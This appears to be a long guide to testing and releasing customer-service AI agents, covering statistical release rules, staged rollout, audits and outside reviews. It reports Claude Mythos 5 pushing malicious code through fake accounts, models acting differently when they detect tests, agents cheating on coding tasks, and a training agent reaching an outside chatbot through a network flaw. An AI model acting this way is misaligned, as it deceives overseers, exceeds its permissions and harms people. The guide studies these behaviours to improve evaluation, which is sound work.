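In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but no harm resulted. In a later investigation, AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the better behavior came from better training or from awareness of the test. If the improvement depends on recognizing a test, it may disappear in real use.

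Mythos 5 often made the opposite mistake, treating real people as part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the scenario in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent that breaks the refund policy in a test because it thinks the customer is fake might make the same judgment about a real customer.

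#### Why artificial users and tools may give a test away

Simulated customers and tools contain many clues that a model is being tested. Nubank's specialists could usually spot simulated conversations from the text alone. A simulated tool may return a fee that contradicts the account balance, or an order history in which every price is a round number. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make tool responses and data realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal the test.

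Models can mention a possible test in real use as well as in evaluations. In a discussion of OpenAI's work on simulated deployments, *Predicting LLM safety before release*, one commenter explains that this happens when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. The commenter thinks this is why such remarks were less common in simulations without artificial tools than in real deployments. These remarks are therefore weak evidence that a test environment is unrealistic, unless they are more common there than in production.

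#### Whether recognition changes behavior

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior, while adding it reduced such behavior. In these cases, an ordinary test would make the model look safer than it is.

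peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a simpler change. The task gave a coding agent an obvious opportunity to cheat, and some runs began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated 57% of the time without the line and 53% with it. The author calls the result tentative. It covers one environment, and the author chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere.

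Recognizing an evaluation can also make a model perform worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports work at OpenAI that compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar production situations. During long tasks, the agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations than in production, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing.

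Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's true objective raised success substantially, and naming a false one lowered it. This may help explain why the studies' results conflict, since a model's behavior seems to depend less on whether it suspects a test than on what it thinks the test rewards. Even peralice's extra line named an objective, since it said the benchmark measured behavior.

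The same could happen in customer service. Suppose a simulated Dana insists on using her expired card. An agent that suspects it is being tested on policy compliance may refuse more firmly than it would with a real customer, while one that suspects it is being tested on helpfulness may give in. These experiments did not involve customer-service agents, so the size of any effect there is unknown.

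#### Why counting mentions is not enough

The simplest way to measure whether a model recognizes tests is to count how often it says it is being tested, but a model can notice a test without saying so. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for OpenAI, found such statements in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or mentioned them less often. When AISI asked models directly in a separate set of safety tests, every model could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from deployment data.

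Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they recognize a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs of test awareness were connected to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Most firms can't inspect a model this way, because they rent it from the company that developed it.

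#### Building tests from production traffic

OpenAI tries to avoid artificial clues that a model is being tested by starting from real conversations. Its method, described in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, removes identifying details from conversations in a recent deployment, keeps the opening of each one and has the candidate model continue from there. Because a real user wrote the prompts, the text gives the model less reason to suspect a test. The method also covers ordinary requests in roughly their real proportions, and it can reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to test for.

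Replaying old conversations works best for testing a customer-service agent one reply at a time. To continue a conversation, the firm needs a simulated customer and often simulated tools, so clues that it is a test can return a few turns later. Old conversations also can't cover a service the firm hasn't offered before.

A firm can check for a remaining difference by comparing how the incumbent agent behaves in tests and in production on the same kind of decision. For Dana's top-up, it could count how often the agent confirms the bank account before moving money. If it did so in 98% of 300 simulated conversations and 90% of 300 real ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the gap. The agent might be recognizing the tests, or real customers might be harder to deal with. To separate these causes, the firm could run the openings of the real conversations through the test system, first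 unchanged and then with a line stating what the test measures. If the added line changes how often the agent confirms the account, the agent's beliefs about the test are affecting the score.

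## Setting the release rule and keeping it valid

Any of these failures could reach customers through a release that looked safe. A firm therefore needs a release rule that states what evidence would justify releasing a candidate and how to limit the damage if that evidence is misleading. The firm should write the rule before testing, because a team that has seen the scores and wants to ship can find a reason to accept almost any of them.

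### The rule as a procedure

1. State the decision. Name the exact candidate, the version it would replace and the customers who would get it. "Should version 12 replace version 11 for refund requests?" is a question that a test can help answer, while "Is version 12 good?" is too vague.
2. Fix the measures, the margins and the number of runs. Define a serious failure, and say which results would call for more data. Someone outside the team that built the candidate should keep the dated document and the tasks reserved for the final test.
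3. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, during the same hours.
4. Correct for the judge's errors, using labeled runs from both versions.
5. Read the disputed runs: those where two graders disagree, where one grader changes its verdict on a second reading, or where any grader reports a serious failure. The readers should not know which version produced a run. If they find a faulty task, remove it from both scores and record the reason.
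6. Apply the rule. The firm releases the candidate, rejects it, or collects the additional data specified in step 2.
7. Release in stages, with a limit at each stage that sends customers back to the incumbent.

A manager may have a good reason to overrule the result. Nubank's team was probably right to pursue a model that did badly on one criterion in simulation. But the team revised the prompt first, and under a rule like this one, the revised agent would be a new candidate and need its own test.

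### A worked case

A hypothetical online store handles 10,000 refund conversations a month. The model behind its agent is about to be withdrawn by the supplier, so the store has built a candidate agent on a newer model. The candidate can be slightly worse than the current agent, but not much worse. A non-inferiority test checks whether the data rule out a drop in performance larger than a fixed margin.

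The store's rule has three parts:

- **Success:** The store subtracts the incumbent's success rate from the candidate's. The candidate passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference is above −3 points, and fails if the whole interval is below −3. If the interval includes −3, the store runs both agents on 300 more tasks and combines the results. It then rejects the candidate unless the whole interval is above −3.
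- **Serious failures:** The candidate must complete 3,750 further runs without a confirmed serious failure. The store defines this as paying the wrong person, paying twice, or revealing another customer's details.
- **Cost:** The candidate may cost no more than $0.12 per conversation. The incumbent costs $0.10.

For the success test, each agent attempts 300 tasks eight times on a staging system, and a program checks the refund records. With the variances assumed earlier, the difference has a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% margin of error of 2.2. The incumbent succeeds in 80.0% of runs. Three possible candidates might do as follows:

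| Result | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.5% | 83.1% | 78.4% |
| Difference from incumbent (points) | +0.5 (−1.7 to +2.7) | +3.1 (+0.9 to +5.3) | −1.6 (−3.8 to +0.6) |
| Confirmed serious failures | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.11 | $0.10 | $0.09 |
| Verdict | Release in stages | Reject | Collect more data |

Candidate A passes all three parts. Candidate B has the highest success rate, but in two runs it read out another customer's address. The team has to find the cause and submit a repaired version as a new candidate.

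Candidate C's interval includes −3, so the store runs the extra tasks. Over all 600 tasks, the difference is −0.9 points with a margin of error of 1.5. The interval now runs from −2.4 to +0.6, and C passes. If the combined difference had stayed at −1.6, the interval would have reached −3.1 and the store would have rejected C.

Each look at the data has at most a 2.5% chance of approving a candidate that is truly 3 points worse, so the chance over both looks is at most 5%. A candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass the success test about 77% of the time at the first look and 97% by the second. The rule allows only one extension because each further look would raise the risk of a wrong approval.

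At $0.25 a run, the success test costs $600 for each agent, and the extra runs for serious failures cost about $940.

#### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary test that finds no significant difference does not show that the candidate is safe. At the first look, C would have shown no significant difference even though it could have been 3.8 points worse than the incumbent. Relying on such a result is more dangerous when the test is small. With 50 tasks run once each, a candidate that was truly 10 points worse would show no significant difference about two-thirds of the time. A non-inferiority test avoids this problem because it is harder to pass with too little data.

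#### Choosing the margin

The margin should be the largest loss the firm would accept in return for the candidate's other advantages. For this store, a 3-point loss would mean 300 more failed conversations a month. If each took $6 of staff time to sort out, the loss would cost $1,800 a month. That may be tolerable if the supplier is withdrawing the old model, but it would not be worthwhile if the store were changing models only to save a cent per conversation, or $100 a month.

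Small losses can also accumulate. A candidate that is truly 1 point worse than its predecessor would pass this test about three times in four. After ten such releases the agent would be 10 points worse, even though each one passed. The store can guard against this by occasionally comparing the current agent with a fixed older version, or by setting a minimum score on an unchanged set of tasks in case the older model is no longer available.

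#### Why a program grades success

A 3-point margin would be very hard to test with a judge. A judge that catches 85% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs would be better than most of the judges described earlier. If people labeled 400 randomly chosen runs of each version, uncertainty about this judge's error rates alone would give the corrected difference a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The more efficient method that starts from the labels would reduce this to about 3.4 points at best. A firm that needs a judge for its main measure should therefore expect to accept a margin wider than 3 points or pay for many more labels.

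### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure

The store requires 3,750 clean runs because it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that serious failures occur in less than 0.1% of conversations. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

With n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1%. But this assumes that the store would notice every failure. If the judge catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s × n), and a judge that catches 80% raises the requirement to 3,750 runs:

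| Upper limit on serious failures | Clean runs if the judge catches all | Clean runs if it catches 80% | Cost at $0.25 a run, catching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 375 | $94 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,750 | $938 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37,500 | $9,375 |

The judge's 80% catch rate is an estimate. Serious failures are too rare for a random sample to contain many, so the store would probably measure the rate by planting failures in otherwise good runs. If the judge caught 40 of 50 planted failures, its true catch rate could be as low as 67%, and the store would need about 4,500 clean runs to allow for that. The judge will also raise false alarms. If it flags 2% of good runs, people will have to read about 75 conversations for each candidate.

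Requiring zero failures can reject an agent that is well within the permitted failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, would have about a 78% chance of at least one detected failure in 3,750 runs. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one in 13,400. A firm could instead allow one failure and require more runs, about 5,900 with the same judge. But a confirmed failure usually points to a specific fault, and it seems better to repair the fault than to calculate whether it is rare enough.

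#### The limit applies only to the situations sampled

The calculation assumes the runs are independent draws from the conversations customers will have. Running 300 tasks 12 or 13 times each would not meet that condition. If a few situations always caused a serious failure and the rest never did, the repeats would add nothing, and 300 clean tasks would support an upper limit of only 1% on the serious failure rate. The store should therefore draw 3,750 different situations at random from recent refund requests and run each one once.

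Even that sample doesn't show how the agent handles situations missing from it, such as a new kind of fraud, a fault in the production servers or a customer who comes back after an hour. One fault can also cause many failures at once. If the payment service starts timing out, hundreds of conversations may go wrong in the same afternoon.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan et al.) recommends concentrating some tests on conditions where failures are most likely or most severe, because random testing may rarely reach them. Suppose payment timeouts occur in 2% of refund conversations. A random sample of 3,750 conversations would contain about 75 timeouts. Even if all 75 were clean, they would only support a limit of 5% on serious failures during a timeout. If the store runs 375 tasks with timeouts and all are clean, the limit falls to 1%. Timeouts could then cause serious failures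 in at most 0.02% of all refund conversations, if the 2% estimate is right.

### Matching the release method to the harm

A limit of 0.1% still allows up to ten serious failures a month at this store. How much that matters depends mostly on whether the store can undo them:

| Change | Harm if it goes wrong | Suitable release |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter greeting | The store restores the old wording within minutes | Automatic, once the candidate passes the rule |
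| New model for refunds to the original card | The store can correct most errors, at some cost | Staged exposure, with an automatic return to the incumbent |
| Refunds to a new bank account | The money may be gone before anyone notices | Human approval of the release and of each payment |

Automatic release is reasonable for changes that are easy to reverse. In the survey that Plumb reports, about a third of respondents who deploy agents already allow it for some low-risk cases. Even a small change still needs the full test, because a single instruction about answer length made Claude Code worse.

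Human approval adds little if the approver sees only the score that an automatic rule would use. OpenAI's staff approved the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after weighing testers' doubts against good metrics. An approver should see the disputed runs, the exclusions and the reasons for any exception, and should have the authority to stop the release on judgment alone.

Approving each action that the firm can't undo is safer than approving the release. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank's agents make no unconstrained or irrevocable decisions about credit, debt or limits, and that customers can contest outcomes. Nubank also designs its tools so that repeating a call has no further effect, which would stop an agent from paying the same refund twice after a timeout. Pan and colleagues would put such limits in separate software that the agent can't override, and treat the agent's permissions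 like those of an "untrusted service account". For example, a cap on refunds in the payment software still applies even if the evaluation missed a fault.

#### Starting with a small share of traffic

Nubank starts new versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. Gupta and colleagues list four measures that the team watches at this stage: the self-service rate, tNPS, transfers to staff and errors. For a bank with more than 100 million customers, 1% can supply a useful amount of data. For the refund store, it is only 100 conversations a month:

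| Share of traffic | Conversations in a month | Expected serious failures at a true rate of 0.1% | Margin of error for the difference in self-service rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 5 | 1.6 |

The margins assume a self-service rate of about 80%. The first stage protects customers but measures little, though it would probably reveal a fault that affects at least 3% of conversations. A live comparison precise enough for a 3-point margin needs about half the traffic for a month. A small firm should therefore plan each stage around the number of conversations required, and run it long enough for customers with unsolved problems to come back.

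#### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the life of a model into research, use by staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model needs a safety review before it moves to each new stage, and the review covers both the model and the safeguards.

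OpenAI's safeguards change from stage to stage. During research, it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. Staff then use the model for real work outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk and relies more on the model's own behavior, on classifiers that block dangerous requests, and on monitoring. After public release, it also investigates suspicious users.

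If a firm first tries a refund agent on its own staff, an agent with access to internal systems can do more damage than it could in a customer chat, even though employees may forgive mistakes more readily than customers do. A safer first stage would be to have the agent draft refunds for staff to approve.

The same report shows why a firm should also test how fast it can stop an agent. On September 20, an agent in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. The refund store handles about 14 conversations an hour, so a delay of two and a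 half hours would expose about 35 more customers to a known fault.

### When the evidence expires

A passed test is evidence about one agent, measured in one way, for one group of customers. Pan and colleagues suggest keeping a written argument, which they call a reliability case, that states the conditions under which the evidence holds and the changes that end its validity. For the refund store, those changes would include:

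| Event | What the store can no longer rely on | What to do before the next decision |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or instructions | The judge's error rates and any pass mark based on its scores | Regrade saved runs and compare the verdicts with human labels |
| New refund policy | Answer keys, grading criteria and old labels | Correct the affected tasks, test them with near-misses, and rerun both agents |
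| New or changed tool | Simulated replies and the evidence on side effects | Run the tasks that use the tool on staging, including failures and timeouts |
| New customer group or language | The mix of tasks, the simulated users and the judge's error rates | Collect human conversations from that group and label them |
| New base model for the agent | Nearly all evidence about the agent's behavior | Repeat the whole evaluation with fresh labels |

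Luo and Gao would also include changes to the labeling guidelines and to the process that produces the reference labels. They note that changing the rules for combining verdicts can shift the reported score even when the conversations stay the same. The store should treat any such change as a new version of the evaluation.

Nubank's move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 shows why a new base model needs a full test. According to Gupta and colleagues, GPT-4.1 had looked up the customer's information before replying, even though its instructions never said to. GPT-5 followed the instructions more literally and skipped the lookup. Adding one sentence to the instructions fixed the problem, and the GPT-5 version then did better with customers, although its answers were wordier. A firm that assumed the old prompt was safe with a stronger model could have released an agent that answered questions about deliveries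 without checking the deliveries.

How much to retest after a small change is less clear. Gupta and colleagues argue that modifying one step of a routine does not require retesting the entire prompt, which makes development much faster. But small changes can cause problems in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. A sensible compromise is to test only the affected part during development, then run the full evaluation on the exact version the firm intends to release. The firm should also restart its count of runs without a serious failure, unless it can explain why the change could not affect such failures.

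### An audit schedule

Some changes happen without anyone deciding on them. Customers ask about new products, a supplier alters a hosted model, or reviewers gradually become more lenient. Regular checks can catch these, and the refund store might use the following schedule:

| How often | Check | Reason to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Total refunds paid, errors, transfers to staff and complaints | Any confirmed serious failure, or an unusual daily total |
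| Weekly | Five runs of the live agent on each of 50 control tasks | A score 6 points below its long-run average |
| Every two weeks | Control conversations with settled labels, hidden among the reviewers' ordinary work | A reviewer misses more failures than the store allows |
| Monthly | Fresh human labels on 200 randomly chosen live conversations | The judge's net detection rate is clearly below the figure used in the rule |
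| Quarterly | New tasks, a comparison of offline and live results, and a practice return to the previous version | Offline and live results favor different versions, or the return takes too long |

With 250 runs a week, the score on the fixed control tasks has a standard error of about 2 points. A 6-point threshold will rarely cause a false alarm, but it will miss small declines. The runs cost about $63 a week.

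The monthly sample is small for checking a judge. If 20% of the conversations are failures, the sample contains about 40 failures, and the estimate of the judge's sensitivity has a margin of error of about 12 points. Combining three months reduces the margin to 7 points. The store could find more failures by labeling extra conversations that the judge flagged, but it would have to weight the results to match ordinary traffic, because otherwise the judge would seem to catch a larger share of failures than it does.

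Meta puts control conversations in reviewers' normal queue without marking them, so reviewers can't take extra care over them. Luo and Gao also keep two sets of reference labels. Meta tests new versions of a judge against a fixed set checked by experts, while audits keep updating the other set to reflect current conversations. If accuracy falls, the team investigates both the judge and the reviewers before deciding which is at fault.

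Perfect agreement between reviewers and auditors can also be a warning sign. Late in Meta's audit, the reviewers' labels began to match the audited labels on every measure. Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable rather than perfect. A firm that sees the same pattern should check whether its auditors are still reaching their own conclusions.

### Outside checks

An outside reviewer can find weaknesses that the firm's own staff have stopped noticing, but only if the reviewer is given enough information. The clearest recent examples are reviews of the risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August 2026 report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned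 models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not find the report adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

They described the review as relatively lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part, though it removed nothing.

METR had much more access when it examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can check less of the reasoning this time because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR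 had found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

In each case the reviewers agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but disputed part of the argument for it. A firm that hires a reviewer for a refund agent should likewise ask both whether the release seems safe and whether the evidence shows it. To judge the evidence, the reviewer needs the trajectories, human labels, excluded runs and the version of the rule that the firm wrote before testing. The contract should also let the reviewer say what the firm withheld.

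Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outside audits of frontier models can achieve much yet, because the companies do not make structured, standardized claims that an auditor could verify or disprove. A refund agent is easier to audit, because another team can use the saved runs to check a claim such as "The candidate's success rate is no more than 3 points below the incumbent's on these tasks."

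### Formal requirements

No official standard sets a pass mark for a customer-service agent. The closest US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft on automated evaluations of language models and agents. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

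The NIST draft focuses on what models can do. In a comment on it, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is not enough and asked NIST to make reliability a separate evaluation objective. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover agent evaluations, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to the NIST draft, a METR protocol and the work of Rabanser and colleagues. A firm can use these documents as checklists but has to choose its own margins.

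The newest AI laws mostly concern the companies that develop powerful models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A store that rents a model to handle refunds is not the main target of either. Banks have more to consider, because the EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and requires evidence of their accuracy and robustness. An agent that decides a credit limit may fall into that category, while one that only explains the limit may not. Banks also have to fit agents into their existing rules. Gupta and colleagues describe logging every tool call at Nubank, with sensitive fields masked and retention periods set to meet legal requirements.

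Ordinary law also applies. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave him inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. In a similar dispute, a firm's release rule and test records could be evidence of the care it took.
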